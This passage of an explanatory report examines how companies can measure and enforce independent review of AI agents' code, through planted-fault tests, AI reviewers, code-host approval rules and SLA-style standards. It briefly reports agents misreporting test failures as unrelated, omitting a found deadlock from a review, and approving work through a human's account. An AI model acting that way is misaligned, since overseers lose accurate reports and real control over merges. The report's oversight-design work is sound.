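| Reviewer | Seeded faults missed | Producer's own flaws missed | ρ | Escapes per 1,000 changes |
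|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who directed the agent | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 25 |
| Outsider | 30% | 36% | 1.2 | 18 |

The outsider knows the code less well and misses more of the seeded faults. His ρ of 1.2 suggests that the producer's flaws are slightly harder to find than the seeded ones. That small difference can't explain the engineer's ρ of 2.5, so most of her excess probably comes from having taken part in the work. The outsider is the better reviewer here because fewer flaws escape him. But the engineer would be the better choice if she missed only 10% of seeded faults and 25% of her own, because only 12 or 13 flaws would escape, even though her ρ would still be 2.5. A company should pick its reviewer by the last column and use ρ to decide what to fix. Someone with a high ρ needs more distance from the work, but more time or training may help a reviewer who misses many faults of both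 kinds.

The table also doesn't show what happens if both of them review every change. Of the 25 flaws that get past the engineer, the outsider would miss nine at his usual miss rate of 36%. But those 25 are probably harder to catch than average. If he misses 60% of them, 15 remain, and his review has removed 10 flaws per 1,000 changes. At 20 minutes a change, that is about 33 hours of reading for each additional flaw he catches.

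A fair test would have two engineers on the same system each direct agents through 20 or more changes, then review both their own set and the other's. Any difference in skill between them would then largely cancel out. Whoever runs the test should seed the faults before either engineer sees the finished code, because people may recognise an edit made after they last saw it.

For human reviewers of agents' work, ρ is still only a proposal. Ghanem reports no experiment, even on whether seeing the machine's verdict first raises a reviewer's ρ. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to report what share of seeded flaws gets past their AI monitors and human reviewers, and note that nobody has published a comparable test of the humans. Existing experiments provide at most one of the two numbers in the ratio. For example, Anthropic's testers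 blocked 13.6% of altered commands, which gives a miss rate for planted dangers but nothing to compare it with.

### Planting faults safely

Past incidents are a good source of seeded faults because they show what really goes wrong at the company. A specialist can reintroduce an old bug in a different part of the code so that reviewers don't recognise it. Some faults should also be made by deleting code. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. Seven errors were missed by every reviewer, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The missing limit on wrong guesses was also an omission, and a test with only wrong lines of code wouldn't measure whether reviewers notice omissions.

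Litvak didn't measure false alarms and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. A company can measure false alarms by mixing in similar changes that have no fault, so that a reviewer who rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score.

The producer's own flaws are harder to collect, because the most important ones are those nobody noticed. Specialists would have to examine finished changes much more thoroughly than a normal review does. If 5% of changes have a flaw, they would need to check about 1,200 to find 60 flawed ones. Checking only the riskiest tenth, where nine of every 30 changes had a flaw in the earlier example, would reduce this to 200.

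Seeded faults must never reach customers. The safest method is to run the test in a separate copy of the code that has no connection to the live product. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes a similar test using AI systems told to sabotage their work, warns that such an environment may be less realistic. Reviewers may also guess that their decisions there have no real effect.

Placing faults in the ordinary review queue is more realistic but also more dangerous. The merging software needs a list of the test changes so that it can block them whatever the reviewer decides. The internal auditor can keep that list, tell the reviewer the answer as soon as he decides, and confirm that the change is closed. Agents also must not have access to the test branches, because one may copy a planted fault into real work.

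The number of faults in a test limits what a company can conclude from it. A reviewer who misses 5% of faults on average would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 60 faults in a test (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). So at 95% confidence, a perfect score on 60 faults only rules out miss rates above about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes a perfect score on about 300 faults.

Imperfect scores are also less precise than they look. A reviewer who misses 12 of 60 flaws has a measured miss rate of 20%, but his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 32%. The ratio of two such rates is even less precise. If he also misses 30 of 60 flaws made by the producer, the estimate of ρ is 2.5, with a range of about 1.4 to 4.4. With the same miss rates but only 20 flaws of each kind, the range would include 1, and the company couldn't tell whether he shared the producer's blind spots.

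One seeded change a day among the 30 that the five reviewers read would produce 60 results in 12 weeks and take 20 hours to read. That is enough to give a rough figure for the team but not for each reviewer. Ghanem also wants separate figures for each type of fault, which would multiply the number of results needed, and a new measurement whenever the company changes its AI model.

### What airports learned from planted threats

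Airports have planted test items for many years without bringing in real weapons. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and afterwards tells the screener whether he spotted it. Screeners detect fewer threats when threats are very rare, so the planted images also keep them alert. The method also gives them feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

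Screeners usually do well on these images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report detection rates of 80% to 90%, including 88% at the European airport they studied. They had 51 screeners there rate a sample of 600 images. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they found that 34% of the images looked wrong in some way. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. Such flaws affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

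Riz à Porta and colleagues think the method still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic. But they warn that screeners may learn to look for the signs of a fake. A code reviewer could likewise learn to recognize seeded faults if the same specialist wrote them all and always indented code in a distinctive way.

Results are much worse when undercover testers carry real objects through a checkpoint. According to Good Morning America, a 2015 report found that US checkpoints had failed to stop inspectors' weapons or explosive materials 95% of the time. Another round of tests in 2017 went better, though lawmakers still called the performance poor. These figures aren't directly comparable with the image scores, because undercover tests also cover searches, machines and procedures. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reports weaknesses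 in the equipment as well as in the screeners' performance. Still, a high score on planted images doesn't guarantee that a checkpoint works.

Who runs the test also matters. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, let local staff run undercover tests of their own checkpoints. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by Congress's auditors, screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, which suggested that the local results had overstated how well they performed. However, the local tests came earlier, so screeners might have got worse in between.

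GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) has a better comparison, in which local and headquarters teams used the same scenarios over the same periods. Headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than local teams did in three consecutive half-years. The auditors found some likely reasons. At one airport, they saw the official in charge of testing standing at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener told them that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

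A software company can make all of these mistakes. If the engineering manager runs the test, he has a reason to choose easy faults or to warn reviewers that one is coming. If seeded changes always arrive on Monday morning from an unfamiliar account, reviewers will soon learn to be more careful then. TSA's headquarters inspectors now warn the airport's security chief only just before they start, test several checkpoints at once, and leave after one round because word spreads. They also decide before testing which results they will exclude, so that nobody can drop unfavorable results later.

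### Cheaper signs of a working review

Most companies will want a weekly check that doesn't require planting errors. Ghanem lists several indicators, and one of the simplest compares how often a reviewer objects with how often the work is known to be wrong. If 5% of changes are flawed and the reviewer objects to 1% of changes, he is stopping at most a fifth of the flawed ones, even if every objection is right. Even a reviewer who objects to 5% may be objecting to the wrong changes.

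This comparison needs a fairly long record. The chance that 30 changes in a row contain no flaw is about 21%, so a reviewer who approves 30 in a row may have done nothing wrong. For 100 changes, the chance is below 1%. A reviewer who knows about the target can also meet it by sending back a few changes over variable names, so somebody should read a sample of his objections.

Time per review is most useful for catching impossibly fast reviews, such as 600 lines of login code approved in four minutes. A long review is weak evidence of a careful one, because the software may only record how long the page was open, and a reviewer under pressure to look thorough can open a pull request before lunch and approve it afterwards. A reviewer who knows the system well may also be quick and right.

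Judgements that reviewers record before seeing the agent's summary are better evidence. The company can count how many reviews have such a record and how often it differs from the agent's conclusion. If reviewers never disagree with an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, they are probably reading the summary first or writing "looks fine" just to get past the box. The software can hide the summary until the reviewer has saved a judgement, but the company can find perfunctory entries only by reading the records.

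Faults that turn up after release are the closest measure of what the company cares about. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking the share of AI-produced work that proves defective, sorted by how much oversight it had. This sorting can mislead a company that sends its riskiest work to reviewers. In the earlier example, the riskiest 30 of 300 changes had nine flaws, and reviewers found 60% of them. That leaves 3.6 flaws in the 30 reviewed changes, or 12%. The other 270 changes had six flaws, or about 2%. The reviewed changes would have more than five times the defect rate of the others, even though review had removed most of their flaws.

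Late faults are also slow to appear and easy to hide, since a team that wants a good record can log a fault as a new feature request. Popular features will seem worse than obscure ones because more people use them.

The company can remove the effect of risk by choosing at random which changes get a second reviewer. It could choose from the 270 lower-risk changes a day that would otherwise have none, so that no change loses a review. If a review finds 60% of flaws in these changes too, the company would need about 1,350 changes with a second reviewer and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every remaining flaw eventually came to light. The extra reviews would take 450 hours, compared with 20 hours for the 60 seeded faults.

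## Using an AI system as the second reviewer

Few companies can spare 450 hours for extra reviews, so many give the second review to an AI system. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced an AI reviewer for business customers in March. Code output per engineer at Anthropic had grown by 200% in a year, and customers said their reviewers were skimming many pull requests instead of reading them carefully.

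The system, called Code Review, starts when somebody opens a pull request. Several agents search the change for bugs in parallel. Agents then check the suspected bugs to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The engineer gets one summary comment, plus notes beside the relevant lines. On the "remember me" change, one agent might trace what happens to a token when a customer logs out, while another lists what else should end a login. If a token seems to work even after a password reset, a third agent could confirm this before the system reports it.

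The average AI review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The password company has 300 pull requests a day, so reviewing them all at $20 each would cost $6,000 a day. Paying people $60 an hour for the same 100 hours of reading would cost the same, but the company would also have to find the reviewers.

### Comments and prevented faults

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the system. The agents found something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines. In one case, a single changed line looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. The engineer fixed it before merging and later said they would not have caught it alone.

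However, a comment doesn't always prevent a fault, because an engineer can read it and merge the change anyway, or it may concern something harmless. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but an engineer who disagrees with a finding may ignore it without marking it. None of these figures measures how many flaws the agents missed. Anthropic sells the system, and a buyer would learn more from the system's results on seeded faults.

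Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) shows that an AI reviewer's comments can lead to edits without improving test scores. Imbue, an AI company, had one agent write code for real programming problems, a second review it and a third act on the review. Hidden tests scored the code before and after these edits. The average score did not change significantly, and in more than 70% of trials it did not change at all. Some edits were still worthwhile in ways the tests didn't measure, such as one that stopped a program from repeating its set-up every time someone asked for its version number.

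Imbue also ran the process on 15 pieces of code that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues with eight of them, and one ended up broken. Imbue describes a case of this kind in which the reviewer reasonably asked only for more tests of a correct change to how a web browser reads colours. The third agent added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which made the code worse. A test failed, and the agent recorded the failure as unrelated to its changes. If an agent edits the code in response to a review, the company therefore has to check the new version too.

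### Whether a model is independent of the author

An AI reviewer has no bonus to lose and no friendship with the engineer, and can start without having seen the agent's plan. This removes several of the threats accountants worry about. But if Claude both wrote the "remember me" change and reviews it, it may make the same mistakes in both roles.

This arrangement is already common. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests on public GitHub that were written by AI agents and had at least one AI review. For 208,145 of them (84%), the product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it. Copilot wrote and reviewed most of these.

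Four products often reviewed both their own pull requests and those of other products. Three of them wrote 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own. The difference came mostly from a small number of pull requests with many comments, and the products' own pull requests may have differed from the others in size, language and type of project, so it doesn't show that the products were stricter with their own work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had no record of which changes contained faults, or of whether people had also reviewed them. They also couldn't see which model each product was running, and two products may use the same one.

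Stronger evidence of shared mistakes comes from tests with known answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on a measure called *error consistency*. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, they are halfway from 82% to a perfect match, and their error consistency is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as a match, and so that it reflects the probability each model gives to each answer.

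They then had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

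Choosing a reviewer from another company may not avoid the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. The study used multiple-choice tests and models from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not apply to current models reading code.

Different AI coding tools can also write programs that share the same failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI agents, compares 158 pairs of faulty programs, each pair written by two different tools. In 87 of the pairs (55%), both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many had made the same geometry mistake. They needed the smallest circle that contains three points, but computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if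 the points lie almost in a line.

A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. But the worst groups of three failed 419 times, because a vote can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the average share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the expected improvement. Mixing models therefore helps, but a company that assumes that they fail independently will overestimate the improvement.

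Models wrote these programs but didn't review them, and a model may recognise a mistake that it would have made itself. The closest test of reviewing is *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026), by a researcher at Greptile, which sells AI code review. A model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each reviewed the same 1,000 pull requests, 500 by Anthropic's Claude Code and 500 by OpenAI's Codex. The OpenAI model found more of the serious bugs in Claude Code's work, and the Anthropic model found more in Codex's, but only by two or three percentage points. If that advantage held for the password company, where 15 changes a day have a serious flaw, switching to the other company's model for review would catch about two more flaws a week.

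Even that small difference is uncertain. Caridad gives no margin of error, and Greptile used the result to promote a feature that sends each change to a different model from the one that wrote it. Caridad also built his list of known bugs from review comments, so it probably leaves out the bugs that every reviewer missed, which matter most for judging independence.

Ghanem explains that changing the vendor may achieve little because two vendors' models usually learn from much of the same public code, including its insecure patterns. He cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. Conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs work differently, so they can catch flaws that two models share, but only the kinds they were built to detect.

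An AI reviewer is at least easier to test than a person. The company could give it 300 seeded faults for about $6,000, and it wouldn't tire or remember them from earlier tests. To estimate the coincident-failure ratio, the company would still need a collection of the producer's own flaws, which are just as hard to find whether the reviewer is a person or an AI.

### Judging requirements and research

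An AI reviewer may well know more about password security than the engineer. Limits on wrong guesses are common practice, so it could point out that the reset feature has none, even though nobody asked for one. But it doesn't know what this company wants. The task sets remembered logins to last 30 days, but a product manager asked for 90 in a chat message. If the agent uses 30 days everywhere, a reviewer that sees only the task and the code has no reason to object, because the two match.

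Models sometimes flag questions that a person needs to answer. One comment that Caridad collected from Claude Opus 4.7 read, "Worth confirming this is intentional UX" (user experience). The question is useful, but another model can't settle it by rereading the code, so Ghanem leaves decisions about requirements to people.

Research has a similar problem, since somebody has to judge whether a project is worth doing before anyone can check whether an agent did it correctly. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. From these scores they selected 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers'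 choice in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree in 77%.

A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test this small, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

The human standard was not very reliable either. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons, and Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by keeping clearer cases. The test also measures agreement with experts, so it can't show which proposals would have led to good research. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the people had only about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and had no web search.

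Fable 5 did better when the two proposals answered different research questions, agreeing with the researchers in 69% of 74 such pairs. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how well each one answered it. Baig and colleagues think future models could do as well as people, but for now these results are a poor basis for letting a model choose which projects to fund.

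### Three positions on human review

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, takes the most radical position. In rules published in February 2026, its AI team said that people must neither write code nor review it. People describe scenarios that the software must handle and hide them from the coding agents. The team tests the software on these scenarios, using imitations of outside services such as Slack, and an AI model judges whether the results would satisfy a user.

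A serious argument for using an AI system as the second reviewer is that people who approve code in a hurry catch few flaws, while Anthropic's permission classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Ghanem also cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and 18 real, previously unknown ones.

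But StrongDM's method depends on human judgement, because a person has to think of the scenarios. If the engineer writes both the task and the scenarios for the "remember me" box, she may forget about password resets in both. The software would then pass every scenario and still leave a thief logged in after a password reset. Under these rules, the company needs an independent person to write or check the scenarios, even if nobody reads the code.

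Anthropic takes a less radical position, in which Code Review comments on changes but a person still decides whether to approve them. This keeps someone responsible for the merge, but that person may do little more than read the AI's list. If the list is empty, approving the change is like agreeing with the nurse who holds up the syringe and says "7.5, yes?" without working out the dose yourself. Any flaws the AI missed will then get through.

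A third option is for people to review only selected changes, as Vercel and Meta do. A company can combine this with AI review of every change. To compare the options, we return to the company with 300 changes a day, 15 of them seriously flawed, and assume that an AI reviewer finds 55% of the flaws, which is near the middle of the range in Greptile's test. As before, people find 60% of the flaws in the changes they review, and the riskiest 30 changes include nine of the 15 flawed ones. We also assume engineers correctly fix everything the reviewers find.

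| Arrangement | Flaws found per day |
|---|---|
| People review the riskiest 30 changes | 5.4 |
| AI reviews all 300, and people only act on its list | 8.3 |
| AI reviews all 300, and people also review the riskiest 30 for themselves | 10.7 if their misses are unrelated |

The last figure would be lower if people and the AI tended to miss the same flaws. In the riskiest 30 changes, the AI would miss about four flaws. If people caught only 40% of those instead of 60%, the total would be 9.9, which is still well above the result for AI review alone.

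The 55% is probably too high, because Greptile's test left out bugs that nobody had noticed. But having AI review every change would still find more flaws than the five human reviewers, as long as it caught over 36% of them. A company with far more changes than people can read therefore has good reason to use AI review. It also has good reason to keep its human reviewers for the riskiest work, and to have them record their own judgement before they see the AI's findings.

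### When the engineer controls the AI reviewer

An AI reviewer also creates work for people, who have to decide whether each finding needs a fix. Code Review averages half a finding on each small change, so 300 small changes a day would produce about 150 findings. The engineer who directed the agent is the obvious person to judge them, because she knows the code and can often recognise a false alarm at once.

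The engineer is also the person with the most reason to dismiss a real fault. Suppose the AI reviewer reports that a password reset leaves other devices logged in. She has promised the feature by Friday, so she marks the finding as "intended behaviour" and merges the change. When the former login developer made the same objection, he could refuse to withdraw it and take the dispute to the accountable owner. An AI reviewer's comment does not stop her unless the company has set it to block the merge or go to someone else.

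The engineer's instructions can also keep the finding out of the review. Caridad found that GPT-5.5 posted only one or two comments per review when it used OpenAI's standard review instructions, which told it to report only what the author would fix. In one case, the model identified a deadlock (two operations blocking each other forever) in its reasoning but left it out of its review. It reported the deadlock after Caridad asked for a more thorough review. An engineer who adds "only report bugs that must be fixed before release" may just want a shorter list, but she could cause the model to omit the most important bug.

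Other settings have similar effects. Code Review's administrators choose which repositories it covers and can cap the company's monthly spending. Reviewing 300 changes a day for 20 working days at $20 each would cost $120,000, so a $60,000 cap would cover only half of them. If the engineering manager decides which half, his team has chosen which of its own work gets a second review. An engineer could also try several AI reviewers and keep the most favourable result, much as the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied relied on their most lenient reviewer.

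The AI reviewer's instructions, model, coverage and budget are part of the company's checks, so someone outside the engineering team should control them. The head of security is a sensible choice. Engineers can suggest changes, since they will be the first to notice if the reviewer keeps raising the same false alarm. Before accepting a suggestion, the head of security can test the old and new settings on the same deliberately planted faults to see whether the new settings miss any that the old ones caught.

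Sending every dismissal to an outsider would take too much reviewing time. If ten of the 150 daily findings are serious and engineers dispute half of those, the security reviewer has five disputes to settle, which would take 50 minutes at ten minutes each. Engineers can dismiss the minor findings themselves, as long as they give a reason and the internal auditor reads a sample. The sample matters because the AI also decides which findings are minor, and it may have ranked the stolen laptop among them.

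## Enforcing the separation in tools, and what to do with only one person

On a busy Friday, the engineer might merge the "remember me" change without waiting for a reviewer, even if company policy requires one. The company can prevent this through its code host, the service that stores the shared code. GitHub and GitLab, the best-known hosts, can block a merge until the right people have approved the change.

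### Settings that block a merge

On GitHub, an administrator can protect the main branch, which holds the shared code, and then require a certain number of approvals for every pull request into it (GitHub, *About protected branches*). Authors can't approve their own pull requests (GitHub, *Approving a pull request with required reviews*), so requiring one approval normally brings in a second person.

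Some optional settings close ways around this rule:

- *Code owners* are people who must approve changes to particular files. If the security team owns the login files, approval from a friendly colleague isn't enough.
- GitHub can cancel an approval when the code changes afterwards. Otherwise the engineer could get ten lines approved and then have her agent add 200 more.
- GitHub can require approval of the latest upload, or *push*, from someone other than the person who made it. A reviewer then can't rewrite part of a change and approve his own version.
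- The company can limit who may dismiss a review. Without that limit, the engineer could dismiss the security reviewer's objection while he is on holiday.

By default, none of these rules apply to administrators, and in a small company the engineer may well be one. The company can extend the rules to administrators, but an administrator could still switch a rule off, merge a change and switch it back on. Someone with no features to deliver, such as the head of security, should hold the administrator rights. The list of code owners is a file in the shared code, so the head of security should own that too.

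### An agent with its own account

All these rules compare accounts. If an agent opens a pull request under its own account, the host lists the agent as the author, so the engineer who directed it could supply the required approval herself. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for developers, describes this way around the ban on self-approval.

A common way of counting approvals also stops working when an agent is the author. CCUF's *How should I setup GitHub approvals for the IT or Editors*, advice from a forum on security certification, treats opening a pull request as the author's own approval, so a team that wants two people to agree would require one further approval. If an agent opens the pull request and the engineer approves it, only one person has agreed.

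GitHub has closed this gap for its own coding agent, Copilot. In July 2025, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* said that users could not approve a pull request they had started by assigning a task to Copilot. About a week later, GitHub let these users approve the pull request but didn't count their approval towards the required number, as the partly translated Spanish version, *Revisión de una solicitud de incorporación de cambios creada por Copilot*, shows. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* still gives that rule in 2026.

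Both versions require another reviewer to approve the change before it merges. The newer one usefully lets the engineer record that she has tried the feature, but a colleague who glances at the page may mistake her approval for an independent one.

GitHub describes this rule only for Copilot. If the company uses Devin, which has its own bot account, the engineer may still be able to approve work that she directed. The company could require two approvals for agents' pull requests, one from her and one from an outsider. A GitLab customer asked for a similar rule in the feature request *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits*, with two human approvals for AI-written changes and one for the rest. Without such a feature, a company may have to require two approvals for everything or write its own check.

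### An agent using the engineer's account

If the agent works under the engineer's account, GitHub treats her as the author of its changes and stops her from approving them. But the agent can use her account to approve a colleague's work, as agents did with Manji's account at Bashi AI.

GitHub (2022) dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Users could get an automated workflow to approve their pull requests, so GitHub added a setting that prevents this. The setting can't stop an agent that is logged in to a person's account, because GitHub treats the agent's actions as that person's.

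The record therefore omits who directed the work if an agent uses its own account, and omits the agent's role if it uses a person's account. GitLab records both. When the engineer asks GitLab's agent for a change, GitLab names her as the author of the merge request (its term for a pull request) and the agent as the author of the code. *Composite identity*, a GitLab guide for customers, explains that this is because prompting an AI system to write code is the same as writing it for compliance purposes. The guide cites standards such as SOC 2, which typically require different people to write and approve a change.

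The exception is an agent that runs on a schedule, because its merge requests have no human author. The engineer who set up a nightly agent could approve its work the next morning unless another company rule forbids it.

### Two engineers steering one agent

Suppose the engineer assigns the "remember me" box to Copilot, and a colleague then comments, "@copilot, make this work in the phone app too." GitHub doesn't count the engineer's approval, because she started the pull request. But under the July 2025 rules, GitHub could count the colleague's approval even though he requested the latest change. If the company requires only one approval, he can give it, and nobody uninvolved in the work has to review it.

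GitHub offered a partial remedy. If the company also required separate approval of the latest push, the pull request needed one more approval than usual. Someone other than the engineer would then have to approve it along with the colleague, but that person might also have steered the agent. GitHub's current help page doesn't mention the extra approval, so a company should check for it on a test pull request before relying on it.

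GitLab can bar both engineers from approving the agent's changes. It records the person behind each change as the *committer*, but the company has to turn on the setting that stops committers from approving.

A company can build something similar on GitHub. According to GitHub, Copilot's commits list the person who requested them as a co-author. A small program could compare those names with the approvers and report a failure if every approver had also steered the agent. The company would have to set GitHub to accept this result only from that program, because otherwise anyone with write access could report a pass.

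The roles are easier to separate if the reviewer never instructs the agent. Copilot used to decide whether a comment called for more work, so a reviewer's remark could become an instruction. Since August 2025, it has acted only on comments that mention it by name (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent*, 2025). The reviewer can now describe a fault in a comment that doesn't mention Copilot and leave the engineer to tell the agent what to do about it.

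### When Copilot gives the approval

In 2025, GitHub promised in *Code review in the age of AI* that developers would always make the final decision about merging. A preview released in September 2026 lets Copilot's code review submit an approval that counts towards the required number. The feature is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), and administrators can limit it to particular files. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if someone pushes new code, as it does with a human reviewer's.

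A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent. Neither announcement explains whether Copilot can give a required approval to a pull request that it wrote. If it can, a company that requires one approval may need a person only to press the merge button.

It makes sense to let Copilot approve help pages and other work that the company would merge without a separate reviewer anyway. The company should leave Copilot's approval off for login code, payments and tests. If a company requires two approvals and lets Copilot supply one, only one person has to approve the change.

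### Two people under the SLSA standard

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for protecting software against tampering. At Level 4, the highest level for source code, SLSA's *Source* document requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. Trusted persons must be human, so an approval from Copilot doesn't count. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent uploads the change under its own account, two people have to review it, and the engineer who directed the agent can be one of them.

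Organisations may exempt a "trusted robot" from this rule, provided that no single person can influence its identity or code. SLSA's example is Dependabot, which updates the outside software a program uses. A coding agent that does whatever one engineer asks is a poor candidate, because the exemption would let her merge anything she could get it to write.

Level 4 is meant to stop one person from changing the software alone. Two engineers who steered the same agent could satisfy it, because it doesn't require either of them to be uninvolved in the work. A company that also wants independence has to require that at least one of the two had no part in the change.

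SLSA does help when an administrator briefly switches off a rule. The company must show that it has enforced its rules without a break. If someone merges a change during a five-minute gap, the company can claim continuous enforcement only from a later version of the code.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied requiring this. Amazon itself said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

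The evidence is stronger for a broader, temporary rule. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that for 90 days, two people had to review each change to about 335 critical systems. As NDTV describes it, the rule wasn't limited to AI-assisted work, so it wouldn't contradict Amazon's denial.

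Amazon has also confirmed that after an outage in December 2025, its cloud business, AWS, made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon blamed the outage on misconfigured access controls and denied that AI had caused it.

Sign-off by a senior engineer would have been a weak form of separation anyway, because that engineer may have set the task or promised the feature to a customer.

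The outages also show why software has to enforce approval rules. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes an internal document that traced some failures to two-person authorisation that was "either lacking or bypassed". NDTV reports that, according to Amazon's documents, a change that had skipped the formal approval process caused an outage on 5 March and the loss of 6.3 million orders.

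### When there is nobody else

A required approval is no use to someone who works alone. In GitLab's *Advise that Approvers cannot approve their own Merge Requests*, a project's only collaborator pointed out that, with one approval required, nobody could approve their changes. A solo maintainer can remove the requirement or approve changes from a second account. Removing it is better, because a second account creates a false record of review. SLSA's Level 2 is a more realistic goal. It is meant for organisations of any size and requires a reliable history of who changed what and when, but not a second person.

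Baum and Laux offer two remedies for when one person has to both run a process and oversee it. The first is *layered oversight*, which divides oversight into three levels: watching individual decisions as they happen, looking for patterns across many decisions, and checking that the organisation follows the law and its own rules. If the person doing the work also has to watch the individual decisions, someone independent can still take one of the other two levels.

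For example, suppose reset codes stop arriving at 3 a.m., and the only engineer on duty has an agent write a fix. She merges it alone because customers would otherwise stay locked out until morning. The security reviewer reads the fix at nine, and once a month the internal auditor reads all the month's overnight exceptions together. The auditor might notice that engineers have switched off the limit on wrong guesses during four outages, although each had a good reason at the time.

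The later reviews can't protect customers between 3 and 9 a.m., so the company should limit what the engineer can do alone. She can restore yesterday's version or switch the feature off, since both are easy to reverse. Deleting customer records should wait for a second person, even if that means waking someone. GitLab has a trial feature that makes agents ask for approval before they write or delete anything, and projects can tighten their group's rule but not loosen it. That wouldn't provide a second person, though, because at 3 a.m. the agent would be asking the same tired engineer.

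Baum and Laux also suggest designing the system to show where the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. This suits a sole specialist, such as the only person in a company who understands its encryption. After she records her verdict on a change, the software shows her the results of older tests and of an AI reviewer whose settings she doesn't control. She must answer each disagreement in writing before the change merges. A colleague who knows too little about encryption to judge her answers can still check whether she has skipped any and ask her to demonstrate the ones she gave.

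These arrangements, like review swaps between teams, restore only part of what a separate reviewer would provide:

| Arrangement | What it restores | What it does not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams review each other's risky changes before they merge | An outsider's judgement while there is still time to act on it | Knowledge of the system; each team also has a reason to go easy on the other |
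| An outsider reads a sample after the changes merge | An outsider's judgement, and an estimate of how many flaws get through | Protection for customers in the meantime |
| Software blocks irreversible actions | Time to correct a mistake | A second judgement; nobody will reverse a mistake that nobody has noticed |
| Software shows disagreements with a benchmark | A reason to look again | An independent decision; the benchmark may also share the person's mistake |

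For a solo maintainer, later review of a sample of changes is the option that takes the least work. They could swap samples with a maintainer from another project. But this catches few flaws directly. If the other maintainer reads eight of the month's 40 changes, chosen at random, and finds 60% of the flaws in them, the review will catch 12% of all the flaws. It is mainly useful for showing the solo maintainer what kinds of mistakes they tend to miss.

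### An arrangement for three people

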